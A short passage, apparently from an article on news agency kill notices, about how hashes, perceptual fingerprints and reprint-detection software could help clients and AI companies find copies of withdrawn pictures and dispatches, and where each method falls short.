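Agencies could also make copies of withdrawn items easier to find. A hash in the kill notice would identify exact copies of a picture but miss any that a client had resized. A fingerprint, a code computed from what the picture looks like, can still identify a picture that has been cropped or captured in a screenshot, though IPTC warns that it sometimes matches the wrong file. For text, the software that Metales and colleagues used to find reprints could help clients and AI companies find and delete copies of a withdrawn dispatch, but it would probably miss a chatbot's paraphrase.
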